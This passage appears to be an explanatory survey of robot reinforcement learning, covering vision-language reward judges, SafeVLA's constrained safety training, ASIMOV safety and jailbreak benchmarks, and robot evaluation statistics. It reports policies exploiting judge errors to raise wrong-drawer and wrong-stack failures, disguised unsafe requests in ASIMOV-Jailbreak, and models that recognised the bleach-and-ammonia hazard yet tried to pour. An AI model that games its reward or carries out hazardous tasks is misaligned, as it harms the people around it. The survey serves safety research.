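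In a second task, the arm had to stack a red cube, with another cube nearby as a distraction. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so each wrong stack took the place of a correct one. In one arrangement, Robometer scored wrong stacks higher than correct ones, and training increased wrong stacks from 20% to 69% of runs. In two other arrangements, Robometer scored correct stacks higher, and training eliminated the wrong ones.

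### Remedies for a flawed judge

**A human audit.** Luo and colleagues propose checking the judge before training. Developers run the starting policy, label each outcome and compare the judge's average scores for each type of outcome. If wrong-object failures score above the runs they could replace, training will probably make them more common. The check correctly predicted the result in all nine of their studies, seven of them before training. It needs 120 to 512 labelled runs, compared with 5,040 runs in one round of training, so a person could do the labelling from video. But someone has to think of the failure in advance, and training can produce behaviour that the starting policy never showed. As with the frozen reward models in Atari, a judge that works for one policy may fail for a later one.

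**Early stopping.** Wrong-drawer failures increased steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point. Stopping training early would therefore limit this increase but not prevent it, and would give up some of the gain in success rate. The success rate can't show when to stop, because it rises along with the failures.

Averaging the scores of several judges helps only if the judges make different mistakes. On the same starting runs, the average of Robometer's and RoboReward's scores would be 0.78 for wrong-drawer failures, compared with 0.56 for all runs. By Luo and colleagues' rule, a policy trained on this average would still learn to open the wrong drawer. This is a calculation from their figures, not a training result, and a more varied set of judges might do better.

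**Retraining the judge.** Luo and colleagues trained a separate success classifier on the simulator's labels, and it improved the policy without increasing wrong-drawer failures. However, such a classifier needs correct labels for each task, which a general judge is meant to make unnecessary. Luo and colleagues recommend training general judges on more examples of the right action applied to the wrong object. RoboReward's training data already included instructions that named a different object, yet RoboReward gave wrong-drawer failures the same average score as successes. The examples may need to include objects as similar as two drawers in one cabinet.

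**Editing the images.** After each simulated run, a program puts every object that the instruction doesn't mention back where it started, then renders the images again for the same judge. A run that opened only the upper drawer now looks as if nothing happened. Editing the images removed almost all of the increase in wrong-drawer failures, and on the physical arm these failures stayed at 11%. In the stacking task, it eliminated wrong stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%. The method needs no labels, but it works only where a program can move objects back, so it can't be used when training on a physical robot. It would also need changing for tasks in which the robot must move something the instruction doesn't name, such as toys that fill a box.

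### Adapting a judge without true rewards

In *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026) try to improve a judge with facts about the task instead of labels. Their judge converts an image and a written goal into two lists of numbers and uses the similarity between the lists as the reward. These rewards are often noisy, and small visual changes can alter them.

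In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, a pole that leans 15 degrees to the left is as good as one that leans 15 degrees to the right. The judge should therefore give an image and its mirror image the same score. One of the method's two losses is

loss = ½ × spread of scores that should be equal − ½ × spread of scores that should differ

where the spread is the standard deviation. If the judge scores the two images 0.30 and 0.20, the first spread is 0.05, and training brings the scores closer together. The second term compares the image with different situations, such as an upside-down pole, so that the judge can't reduce the loss by giving everything the same score. The other loss makes changes in the reward proportional to changes in the state, which removes sudden jumps.

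The researchers tested the method on four simulated tasks, including reaching with an arm and turning a cube in a robot hand. Policies learned faster, and the rewards moved closer to the true ones. The distance between them, where 0 means that both rewards favour the same behaviour, fell from 0.43 to 0.28 on the pole task and from 0.30 to 0.26 on the cube task. Fine-tuning the judge on preference comparisons instead took about 670 to 13,500 comparisons per task to reach the same performance.

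The adaptation used no true rewards, but in the main experiments Koussios and colleagues had first trained the judge on true rewards until it could partly solve the task. A developer with a new task wouldn't have that starting point. People also had to choose the symmetries for each task.

More fundamentally, a judge can be consistently wrong. If it wrongly scores the upper drawer higher from every camera angle, smoothing the scores won't correct the error. Koussios and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't correct a judge that misinterprets the scene.

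### Judges that select training data

A vision-language model can also reduce human work without providing the reward. In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two people supervise twelve physical robots. One takes over remotely when a robot needs help, and the other watches the robots and resets the scenes. A vision-language model divides the robots' unaided runs into segments that make progress, waste time, lead to failure or recover from a mistake. The useful segments and the human corrections both go into the training data for the next round.

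With the same amount of human correction, adding these segments made the gains in success rate 1.5 to 3 times as large. A mistaken verdict can still put a bad segment into the training data, but a person watches the robots in every round and can step in when one starts opening the wrong drawer.

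## Training robots to avoid harm and to decline dangerous instructions

When a single reward covers speed, success and care, a robot can offset the penalty for a collision by finishing sooner. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, therefore counted unsafe events separately from the reward. They used constrained reinforcement learning to train a robot to do its tasks as well as it could while keeping the average count below a limit. This treats safety as a requirement, whereas the methods for learning carefulness as a preference let a user trade care for speed.

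The robot has an arm and moves around simulated homes. It has to find an object in the home, pick up an object in front of it, or fetch an object, which combines the two. Its starting policy, SPOC, learned by imitating expert runs in a simulator.

### What counts as unsafe

A program watches for five kinds of event:

- **Corners:** the robot gets stuck or collides repeatedly in a tight space.
- **Blind spots:** it hits something that it saw earlier but that is no longer in view.
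- **Fragile collections:** it damages or displaces fragile things near the object it is handling.
- **Critical points:** it makes a precariously placed object fall, such as a knife on the edge of a table.
- **Dangerous equipment:** it touches something like a lit stove or exposed wiring.

Each event adds one point to the cost of the run. If the robot keeps colliding in a corner, it gets another point at every step.

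The robot learned to avoid these hazards by encountering them in practice, in scenes drawn from 150,000 computer-generated homes. When the researchers instead trained it in simple one-room scenes without the hazards, its average cost on the search task rose from 1.9 to 5.0 and its success rate fell from 87% to 65%.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

The goal of training is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ b

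where J_R is the expected task reward, J_C is the expected cost and b is the limit. Zhang and colleagues set b to 20% of the cost of a policy trained only for success. On the search task that policy's cost levelled off at 11.6 points per run, so the limit was 2.32.

Gradient methods can't enforce a limit directly, so training uses a multiplier λ to turn the cost into a penalty. PPO then works with a combined advantage:

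combined advantage = (reward advantage − λ × cost advantage) / (1 + λ)

The multiplier changes as training goes on, but never falls below zero:

new λ = λ + α × (average cost − b)

Zhang and colleagues started λ at 0.001 and set α to 0.035. Suppose the robot's early runs cost 12 points on average. One update gives

new λ = 0.001 + 0.035 × (12 − 2.32) = 0.34

A shortcut past a crowded table might have a reward advantage of +0.20 and a cost advantage of +1. Before the update, the top line of the formula is 0.20 − 0.001 = +0.199, so training makes the shortcut more common. After the update, it is 0.20 − 0.34 = −0.14, so training makes it rarer. If the average cost later falls to 1.5, the multiplier drops slightly, to 0.31.

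With a fixed penalty, the developer has to guess in advance how much reward to subtract for each unsafe event. At 0.1, the shortcut would stay attractive however many collisions it caused, while at 10 the robot might learn to stand still. The multiplier lets the developer set a limit on the number of unsafe events instead, and training finds the size of the penalty. Zhang and colleagues tried several fixed penalties, and none that met the limit had as high a success rate as the multiplier.

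At any moment, though, the robot still trades safety for reward at the rate set by the current multiplier. Once the cost is below the limit, the multiplier starts to fall, so the robot has little lasting incentive to be safer than the limit requires.

### Fewer collisions and slightly more success

The table gives the success rate and the average cost per run.

| Training | Find an object | Pick up an object | Fetch an object |
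|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 43.0%, cost 13.5 | 86.0%, cost 10.3 | 14.0%, cost 14.0 |
| Reinforcement learning for success | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 60.5%, cost 43.4 |
| The same with a fixed penalty | 75.0%, cost 4.8 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5%, cost 1.9 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |

Across the three tasks, SafeVLA's total safety cost was 84% lower than that of reinforcement learning for success alone, and its average success rate was about three percentage points higher. Reinforcement learning for success alone more than tripled the safety cost of fetching, probably in part because the robot attempted much more after this training.

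Most of the improvement came from fewer bumps. In a breakdown by type of event, corners and blind spots made up 96% of the safety cost before constrained training and 97% of the reduction. Contact with dangerous equipment was more common with SafeVLA (0.065 per run) than with reinforcement learning for success (0.020), though these events are so rare that the difference could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues describe a consistent improvement in all five categories, but contact with dangerous equipment fell only relative to the imitation policy.

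The limit is also loose, because it is set as a fraction of the unsafe events a careless robot has. Most people would not want a robot in their home that has eight unsafe events every time it fetches something.

A low cost can also mean that the robot did very little. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests SafeVLA's policies, warns that the cost also falls when a run ends before the robot reaches its goal. SafeVLA's success rates are too high for this to be the main explanation for the results in the table. This explanation matters more in a test with impossible tasks, where SafeVLA's average cost was 2.2 and the success-trained policy's was 71.7. The SafeVLA policy often explored for a while and then stopped moving, which most owners would want in that situation.

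### Unfamiliar scenes

When Zhang and colleagues changed the colours, lighting and materials in the search task, the success rate fell by about four percentage points on average. The safety cost rose from 1.9 to between 2.5 and 3.2, which was still far below that of the other methods but above the limit of 2.32 in all four tests. On the fetching task, new colours raised the cost to 15.3. A robot that meets the limit in training may therefore exceed it in a house that looks different.

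In a separate collection of 81 types of scene, including shops and hospitals, the policy succeeded in 39% of runs with an average cost of 1.0, compared with 37% and 10.5 for the success-trained policy.

The researchers also used GPT-4 to find new kinds of unsafe behaviour, such as getting stuck in doorways. The penalty score for these behaviours fell from 11.1 to 0.5, although training had not included them as named categories. But the original five categories covered 95% to 100% of the new events, so these were mostly the same behaviour under new labels. It is still unknown whether the training protects against a substantially different danger. Zhang and colleagues also ran a policy on a physical two-armed robot, which avoided obstacles in their videos, but they give no accident rate.

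### Why a low average can hide a severe accident

Suppose one robot brushes against a door frame twice in every run, causing one point of damage each time. Another touches nothing in 99 runs and then causes 200 points of damage in the hundredth. Both average two points per run, so both satisfy a limit of 2.32 on average damage.

The average also doesn't reflect severity if every event adds one point. A knife that falls on someone's foot counts as much as a scraped wall. With an average of 1.9 points from scrapes, the robot could drop a knife every third run and still stay within the limit. Zhang and colleagues chose equal weights for simplicity and suggest weighting events by severity, but that would only partly help. If a dropped knife counts for 1,000 points and the robot drops one once in 1,000 runs, that adds only one point to the average.

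The method allows a separate, much stricter limit for severe events, although Zhang and colleagues added all five types together. Even with a separate limit, the multiplier adjusts only to events that happen during training, and an accident that occurs once in 10,000 runs has about a 0.3% chance of appearing in a batch of 32 runs.

In the researchers' comparison, SafeVLA eliminated the runs with the most unsafe events. None of its runs accumulated more than 10 points for such events, and its worst total was about one thirty-fifth of the worst total for the policy trained for success. This is good evidence that SafeVLA prevents long series of collisions, but not that it prevents a single serious one.

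*ShieldVLA* (2026) is designed to avoid the trade-off. It trains a network to estimate whether the robot can still stay out of danger from its current position. When the robot can, training maximises the task reward. Near the edge of the safe region, training rewards recovery instead. Across five benchmarks, this lowered the penalty for unsafe behaviour by 57% compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 0.13. The safety scores come from a vision-language model, so mistakes like those of the drawer judges could misplace the edge of the safe region.

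The robot must behave unsafely at some point to learn from either method. *SafeDojo* (2026) moves this unsafe behavior into a learned world model, which predicts both the result of a movement and its safety cost.

### ASIMOV and written rules

A program can detect collisions, but programmers can't write a check for every way a robot could cause harm in a home. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, uses the term "semantic safety" for respecting the many common-sense constraints involved. The company's ASIMOV benchmarks test models on these constraints.

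*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first version of the ASIMOV benchmark, which includes scenes and written situations. It also proposed robot constitutions, which are lists of rules that a model generates from data. Such rules are often too broad; "never pick up a knife", for example, would prevent a robot from emptying a dishwasher. An automatic procedure therefore amends the rules, which can bring a model's judgements closer to people's, whether a person or a model wrote the original rules.

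Google DeepMind also trains on this material. Its robots use an embodied reasoning (ER) model to interpret the scene and plan, and a VLA to move. According to *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the first ER model trained on ASIMOV questions and was scored by how often it agreed with people about whether something was safe. On visual scenes and on situations from real injury reports, it scored about the same as Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general model, so the training seems to have added little, at least on these questions.

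ASIMOV-2.0 added rarer injuries, generated videos and questions about physical limits. The developers also trained models to reason about limits stated in the instructions. For instance, if an arm may lift no more than 2 kg, the model has to work out that a full watering can is too heavy.

In July 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reported that the new planner stopped a humanoid when a person came near and resumed work when the area was clear. ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark released with the planner, tests decisions rather than answers to questions. It measures whether the planner refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when uncertain (Google DeepMind, 2026).

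The newest version is ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026 with Gemini Robotics 2.5. It contains 1,500 requests that disguise unsafe tasks. The published scores conflict. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon, the language model that supervises the robot's decisions, resisted 99.5% of the requests, compared with 82% for ER 2. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, relaying Ars Technica, gives 98.8% and 73.5%, respectively. The two pairs may come from different measures, and both are Google DeepMind's own figures.

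The improvement is large on either account. If each request counts once, the lower figure means 18 of the 1,500 requests succeeded. But a model that refused everything would score 100%, and neither outlet says how often Argon refuses harmless requests. Infobae also reports that safe task completion rose by 33% near obstacles and 43% near people, but it doesn't give the rates before and after.

### Do refusals survive in a robot?

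These scores describe the language model that supervises the robot. The VLA that moves the robot may start from a backbone that developers trained to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning on movements is likely to weaken those refusals. Demonstrations normally pair an instruction with the movements that carry it out, so the training data contain few or no instructions that the policy should decline. A policy that can only output movements also can't refuse in words. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on robot data makes models lose much of their original language ability.

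Some policies may barely use the instruction. *LangForce* (2026) trained one policy with instructions and another without them. On 24 simulated kitchen tasks, the policy trained with instructions succeeded in 47.8% of trials and the other in 44.6%. The difference was small because the scene usually made the task clear. A policy that relies on the scene instead of the instruction might make the same movement whether the instruction is harmless or dangerous.

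Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of a model's refusals before and after fine-tuning on movements. The closest evidence concerns MolmoAct2, a robot model from the research institute Ai2. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, it completed six of the 71 harmful tasks it attempted and never refused for safety reasons. ČT24's *„Probodni, co není chleba.“ AI vícekrát poslechla, robot „útočil“ na panenku* points out that MolmoAct2 can't answer in words, so observers can't tell whether it declined a task or failed at it.

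Refusals can disappear even without fine-tuning. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven general models five dangerous tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner or pouring bleach and ammonia into one cup, and varied only how the models responded.

| How the model responds | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Written instructions for a user | 73% |
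| Written plan for a robot that it controls | 84% |
| Program for a simulated arm | 25% |
| Gripper movements in simulation | 19% |
| Gripper movements, with a list of the objects | 18% |
| Joint angles in simulation | 19% |

On a physical robot, six of the models refused in 18% of 612 trials when they controlled the gripper. Three of the six also controlled the joints directly, and they refused in 41% of those 252 trials.

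In 68 of 70 samples, the models refused to write a plan for putting a lithium power bank into water. They never refused when they moved the gripper, even though they had the same list of objects, so missing information doesn't explain the drop in refusals.

Models also sometimes recognised a hazard and went ahead anyway. Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on the bleach and ammonia in 21 of 22 physical trials with gripper control, but still tried to pour them together in 18 of those 21. In other cases, models missed the hazard. In the 174 runs in which a model went ahead with the can on the burner, it never mentioned pressure, explosion or fire, although the same models raise these dangers in text. Only 12 of 214 refusals came after the robot had started the task, which suggests that the models seldom check for danger again once the robot is moving.

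*SafeAgentBench* (2024) found something similar in simulated households. Better language models made better plans, but they were hardly any better at rejecting hazardous tasks.

The evidence from Sun and colleagues is limited because they used only one wording for each of five tasks and had a language model label the simulated trials. Models also don't always refuse less often when they control a robot. When the task was to stab a doll, Fable gave written instructions in all ten samples, but in the trials that Tom's Hardware describes, it refused all 20 times when it controlled the robot. Refusals learned in text seem to carry over unpredictably to robot control, so developers need to train and test them with the model controlling a robot.

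Safety training should teach robots more than refusal, because a robot that has only learned to refuse could abandon a task when stopping is dangerous. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) labels situations with the response they require. Some tasks are acceptable only with a safety condition, such as carrying a knife with the blade pointing down. If something has already gone wrong, the robot may need to recover or call for human help.

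### Protections outside the learned policy

Conventional safeguards work regardless of what the policy outputs. A controller can cap the robot's speed and force, a collision check can block a movement, and an emergency stop can halt the machine. Retraining the policy or giving it a misleading instruction doesn't weaken them.

One common collision rule limits the speed towards an obstacle according to the distance that remains:

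speed towards obstacle ≤ k × distance

With k = 2 per second, a hand 10 cm from a vase may approach it at up to 20 cm per second, and a hand 1 cm away at up to 2 cm per second. If the policy proposes 30 cm per second at 10 cm, the filter reduces the speed to 20 cm per second.

*VLSA* (2025) added a collision filter to π0.5 without retraining it, which raised its obstacle avoidance rate from 18.7% to 77.9%. The paper criticises methods like SafeVLA's for leaving safety dependent on whatever the network outputs. But its own filter still failed in more than a fifth of trials, and a strict distance rule works only if the robot knows where the obstacle is. Training and filtering therefore complement each other, because a policy trained to avoid obstacles relies on the filter less often.

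Speed is another reason to keep these safeguards separate. A person walking towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres if the robot takes half a second to detect them and stop, but 4.8 metres if a large model takes three seconds. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), benchmarks don't yet measure this full response time on real robots. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says that its models' ability to stop for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", so a factory would still need certified sensors and brakes.

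Conventional safeguards can't catch harm that looks like normal movement, such as a robot putting a can on a burner slowly, gently and without hitting anything. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) includes fixed limits from the industrial robot standard ISO 10218-2:2025 in its tests. It also lists goals that are hard to write as fixed rules, such as pausing when a worker seems distracted and not handing someone a tool blade-first. Stopping isn't always safe either. A walking robot may fall if it loses power, and an arm that freezes while holding a pan over a flame leaves the pan there.

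Google DeepMind compares its semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others may cover. If two safeguards each miss 10% of dangers, and their misses are independent, only 1% of dangers get past both. But neither a force limit nor a collision check would ever stop a robot from mixing bleach and ammonia, so preventing that depends entirely on the model deciding not to pour.

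## Measuring whether an embodied agent has improved

Suppose a robot loads a dishwasher correctly in eight of ten trials before a round of training and in nine of ten afterwards. The extra success may be luck, or the person running the trials may have put the plates in easier positions the second time. Even a real gain may disappear in another kitchen. Developers need tests that account for all three possibilities, and such tests are slow and expensive to run on physical robots.

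### How many runs a comparison takes

If an agent succeeds in eight of ten trials, Wilson's formula, a standard method, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 94% for its success rate. Halving the width of that interval takes about four times as many trials. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* uses a more cautious formula, which gives a range of 80.5% to 95.9% for 90% success in 70 runs and 88.0% to 91.8% for the same success rate in 1,030 runs.

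Comparing two policies takes more runs, because both success rates are uncertain. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, then roughly

runs per policy = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the policies are equally good. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80% power. Telling an 80% success rate from a 90% one takes 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 200 runs per policy. At three minutes per run, including the reset, testing both policies takes 20 hours. Telling 80% from 85% takes about 900 runs per policy.

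Developers want to stop testing early when the answer looks clear, but this produces more false alarms. If they check the results at ten evenly spaced points and stop as soon as the difference passes the usual 5% test, two equally good policies will appear different about 19% of the time. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) offers a rule that lets the evaluator check after every trial and then declare a difference, stop without declaring one, or continue. The rule keeps the overall risk of a false alarm below a chosen limit while balancing the chance of finding a real difference against the expected number of trials. *AnyRank* (2026) applies sequential testing to ranking a whole group of policies.

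Running more trials doesn't remove bias. A tester who knows which policy is running may place the cup closer to the gripper or count a doubtful attempt as a success. If the old policy runs on Monday and the new one on Tuesday, a change in the light or a loose camera can look like progress. Testers can reduce these errors by alternating the policies, hiding which one is running, and writing down in advance what counts as success.

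### Blind comparisons at seven universities

A simulator can restore a recorded scene exactly, as the Playhouse team's Standardised Test Suite did, but seven laboratories cannot all build exactly the same real kitchen. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires conditions to match only within each comparison. An evaluator sets up a scene and writes an instruction, both of their own choosing. A central server assigns two policies at random without revealing their names, and the evaluator runs one after the other from nearly the same starting position. The evaluator then gives each run a progress score from 0 to 100, chooses the better policy and explains the choice.

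The first study collected 612 comparisons of seven policies at seven universities, all using the same type of robot arm. As in BASALT, the researchers used the comparisons for evaluation, not for training.

The plain Bradley-Terry model gives each policy one ability score, θ, and ignores the task. This loses information, because two policies of very different ability will both fail at a task that is hard enough. Atreya and colleagues therefore assume that every comparison belongs to one of several unlabelled groups of tasks:

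P(A preferred to B) = sum over groups t of ν_t × σ(θ_A + ψ_At − τ_t) × [1 − σ(θ_B + ψ_Bt − τ_t)]

ν_t is the share of comparisons in group t, τ_t is the group's difficulty, and ψ_At is how much better or worse policy A does on that group than expected from its general ability. The two σ terms work like the probability that A succeeds and the probability that B fails. The fitting procedure infers all these numbers from the preferences alone.

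Suppose policy A's ability is 1, policy B's is 0, and neither has a speciality. At a medium difficulty of 0.5, A succeeds while B fails 39% of the time, and the reverse happens 14% of the time. At a difficulty of 4, the figures are 5% and 2%, because both policies nearly always fail. The hard task gives much less evidence about which policy is better, although the difference in ability is the same.

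To check the ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task and used the average progress scores from all 4,284 runs as the reference. The task-aware ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the reference, and the plain Bradley-Terry ranking had 0.97. A conventional test, with 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per policy, reached only 0.69. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

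The 0.98 is somewhat inflated because the compared runs make up 1,224 of the 4,284 in the reference, and the rest come from the same scenes and evaluators, whereas the conventional test used different tasks. The result is still good evidence that a varied set of tasks ranks general-purpose policies better than a small fixed set.

### Disputed results and low-confidence leaders

RoboArena has grown since then. Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026) lists 3,883 evaluation sessions and 10,783 runs as of 17 July 2026, and *AnyRank* includes a ranking of 15 policies.

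In June 2026, Pertsch, one of RoboArena's leaders, reported evidence that people had manipulated the benchmark and said that the maintainers had taken steps to protect it (*Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena*, 2026). The evaluators are volunteers who test other people's policies in exchange for tests of their own. According to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams often left assigned evaluations unfinished.

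Hiding the policies' names doesn't fully prevent teams from abandoning comparisons that their own policy is losing, because a team may recognise how its policy moves. If a policy would win 50 of 100 comparisons and its team abandons half of the losing ones, its recorded win rate rises from 50% to 67% (50 of 75). The leaderboard now marks policies with few comparisons. One of these, Spirit, was competing for first place, and the post concludes that no policy is clearly the best.

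Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, instead used up to 30 paid, full-time operators. Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, the operators made 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, factories and food courts. The study covered five VLAs, three general models and four types of robot. Reaching about 90% agreement with the final ranking took 400 to 500 comparisons when the researchers chose the pairs whose order was most uncertain, and about 1,000 when they chose pairs evenly.

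Policy rankings differed widely between robots, so a developer can't assume that the best policy on one robot will be the best on another. After fine-tuning on 100 demonstrations per task, the VLA GR00T N1.7 led on a cheap single arm with an average success rate of 82%, but its average was only 42% on a research-grade arm, where π0.5 led with 84%. Agreement between the rankings on different robots was 0.24, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings.

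### Partial credit and full success

Success rates can't separate policies that all fail. None of the policies that Nguyen and colleagues tested on a humanoid completed any of five tasks, but their average progress ranged from 13% to 23%. Progress scores also help show where a policy fails. When the task was to close a laptop, MolmoAct2 nearly closed the lid in 24 of 25 trials but fully closed it in only seven. G0.5 started to lower the lid in every trial but got it past halfway only once.

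MolmoAct2 had a progress score of 80% on this task but a success rate of 28%. The progress score counts each criterion equally, but a nearly closed lid may be of little use to someone who wants the laptop shut. Progress scores are therefore more useful for deciding what to train next than for deciding whether a robot is ready to use.

Either measure can hide dangerous behaviour. In *RoboColosseum*, operators could stop a run that might damage the robot or its surroundings, and that run then scored zero. They stopped testing LingBot-VLA v2 on one drawer task after a single trial and scored the remaining 24 trials as zero too. A robot that never moved would have received the same score, so developers should report safety stops separately.

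An average score across tasks also depends on the choice of tasks. On RoboDojo, where Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra outranked every robot policy, the overall score is the average of five categories. Astra led DM0.5, the best robot policy, by about three percentage points. Without the category of open tasks, Astra would trail by about three, with 20.4% to DM0.5's 23.7%. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* also notes that Astra's lead depended heavily on the mix of tasks. The 150 trials per task described in *RoboDojo* (2026) make each score fairly precise, but they don't determine which tasks should count.

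Relative ratings can also rise far faster than usefulness. Playground, which sells evaluations, reports in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) that the best policy's odds of beating the older model π0 had reached 104 to 1 by November 2026, after a ninefold increase in relative capability in three months. But a policy can beat π0 without finishing the task. The article also reports that the share of tasks on five benchmarks that the top policy can finish in at least four out of five attempts grew from 25% to 43% over the same three months. In *RoboColosseum*'s comparisons, which used slightly older general models and no training on the specific tasks, no system succeeded in more than 13% of trials in any category of task.

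### Testing in a simulator

A simulator can run thousands of trials overnight, but its results matter only if they predict what happens on a real robot. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) introduced SIMPLER, which recreates two well-known robot setups so that policies trained on real data can run there without further training. Its simulated images closely match the real ones. Simulated and real success rates were strongly correlated, and for one of the robots, the policies ranked in the same order in simulation as in reality on every task but one. Success in simulation predicted real success much better than a policy's error on recorded demonstrations did.

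*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) explains why researchers use several measures of agreement between simulated and real scores. Pearson correlation shows whether the scores rise together in a straight line, but it becomes unstable when all the policies have similar real success rates. Spearman correlation compares only the order of the policies. Mean maximum rank violation measures how much real success rates differ between policies that the simulator ranks in the wrong order. It takes the largest such difference for each policy and averages these across all policies.

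Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 75% and 40% of the time on a real robot. If the simulator swaps the first two, the violations are 5, 5 and 0 points, for an average of 3.3. If it swaps the last two, they are 0, 35 and 35, for an average of 23.3. Spearman correlation is the same in both cases, but a developer who relied on the simulator in the second case could choose a much worse policy.

Researchers also report good agreement for later simulators. NVIDIA reports that rankings in its RoboLab simulator correlate strongly with RoboArena's. *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir et al., 2026) converts real scenes into simulated ones, varies the textures and object positions, and has people compare the resulting videos.

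A simulator can separate good policies from bad ones and still fail to rank similar ones correctly. *AnyRank* compared real results for seven RoboArena policies with results from a learned world model. The overall correlation was high, but mainly because one policy was much worse than the rest. Among the other six, the world model's results predicted the real ones poorly. Some differences on RoboLab's leaderboard are small. On one set of tasks, π0 succeeded in 27 of 420 trials and the policy below it in 24, so another round of tests could easily reverse their order.

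Scores are also harder to interpret when policies are trained inside the simulator. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small policy for each SIMPLER task on scripted demonstrations recorded in the simulator under nearly the same conditions as the test. Together, these policies succeeded in 91 of 96 trials, compared with 92 for X-VLA, a model about 40 times larger with broad training on real and simulated robots. SIMPLER's correlation with real results came from policies trained on real data, so it doesn't apply to policies trained for the test.

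*MESA* (2026) shows why developers may fine-tune policies on simulated data before comparing them in a simulator. Policies trained on real data succeeded too rarely in MESA's simulator to be ranked. After fine-tuning on simulated data, the same types of model ranked in broadly the same order as in RoboArena. This is useful for comparing training methods, but it doesn't test the exact policy that would control a real robot.

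### High scores on LIBERO

LIBERO consists of four groups of ten simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. The groups vary the layout, the objects, the goal or the length of the task. Researchers usually train policies on demonstrations of the test tasks, with small changes in where objects start. Jiang and colleagues counted 79 papers that reported LIBERO results in March 2026 alone.

They built a deliberately simple policy to find out what a high score requires. It had 90 million parameters and was not trained on other robot data. It could not read, so it received a code for the task number instead of an instruction. The table compares it with OpenVLA and with the best published results that did not use reinforcement learning.

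| Group of tasks | Simple policy | OpenVLA | Best published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 99.0% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| Object | 100.0% | 88.4% | 100.0% |
| Goal | 98.8% | 79.2% | 99.5% |
| Long tasks | 92.4% | 53.7% | 98.8% |

The simple policy can't read instructions, yet it averages 97.6% on LIBERO, about the same as Qwen-VLA's 97.9%. The 97.6% is a little optimistic because Jiang and colleagues chose the policy's best version by its test scores. Even so, a high LIBERO score is not evidence that a policy understands instructions. It isn't evidence of a lack of understanding either, because a capable policy would also score well.

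*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) attributes scores above 90% largely to rote memorisation. When objects were moved, the success rates of OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 collapsed, in some groups to 0% and 6%, which broadly supports this explanation. But when Jiang and colleagues drew new starting positions from LIBERO's usual range, the success rates of three policies changed by less than one percentage point. The policies had therefore learned movements that work within a narrow range of positions and fail outside it, rather than memorising the exact test scenes.

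*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) measures how far each policy's score drops on altered tasks, relative to its own score on the unaltered ones. This separates robustness from overall skill, but readers also need the absolute scores. A policy that falls from 98% to 49% loses half of its success rate, while one that falls from 50% to 40% loses a fifth but still succeeds less often in the altered scene.

Many claimed records on LIBERO also beat the previous best by too little to confirm an improvement. Using the published averages, Jiang and colleagues could confirm statistical significance for only 19.8% of them, compared with 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0. The other improvements may be real, but an average doesn't show which scenes each policy solved. Suppose an old policy succeeds in 485 of 500 test scenes and a new one in 490. If the new policy solves five more scenes and loses none, chance alone would produce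 a gain that one-sided about 3% of the time. If it solves all 15 scenes that the old one failed but fails ten others, the figure is about 21%. Publishing the result for every scene would let readers distinguish these cases without further tests.

### What this implies for gains from reinforcement learning

SimpleVLA-RL's gain of eight points on LIBERO with 50 demonstrations per task is weak evidence of general skill. Its gain of 48 points with one demonstration per task is more informative. The same policy was tested on the same tasks before and after practice, and the gain is far too large to be chance. However, it doesn't show that the skill carries over to other scenes. After π0.5 practiced on the standard tasks, its results on altered ones barely changed.

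The gain of about 30 points on RoboTwin 2.0 is harder to explain by a shortcut, because scenes vary much more there and the simple policy trails the best published result by 35 points. The evidence from physical arms is even stronger, because practice in simulation raised success by 20 to 24 points over 164 to 200 trials per policy.

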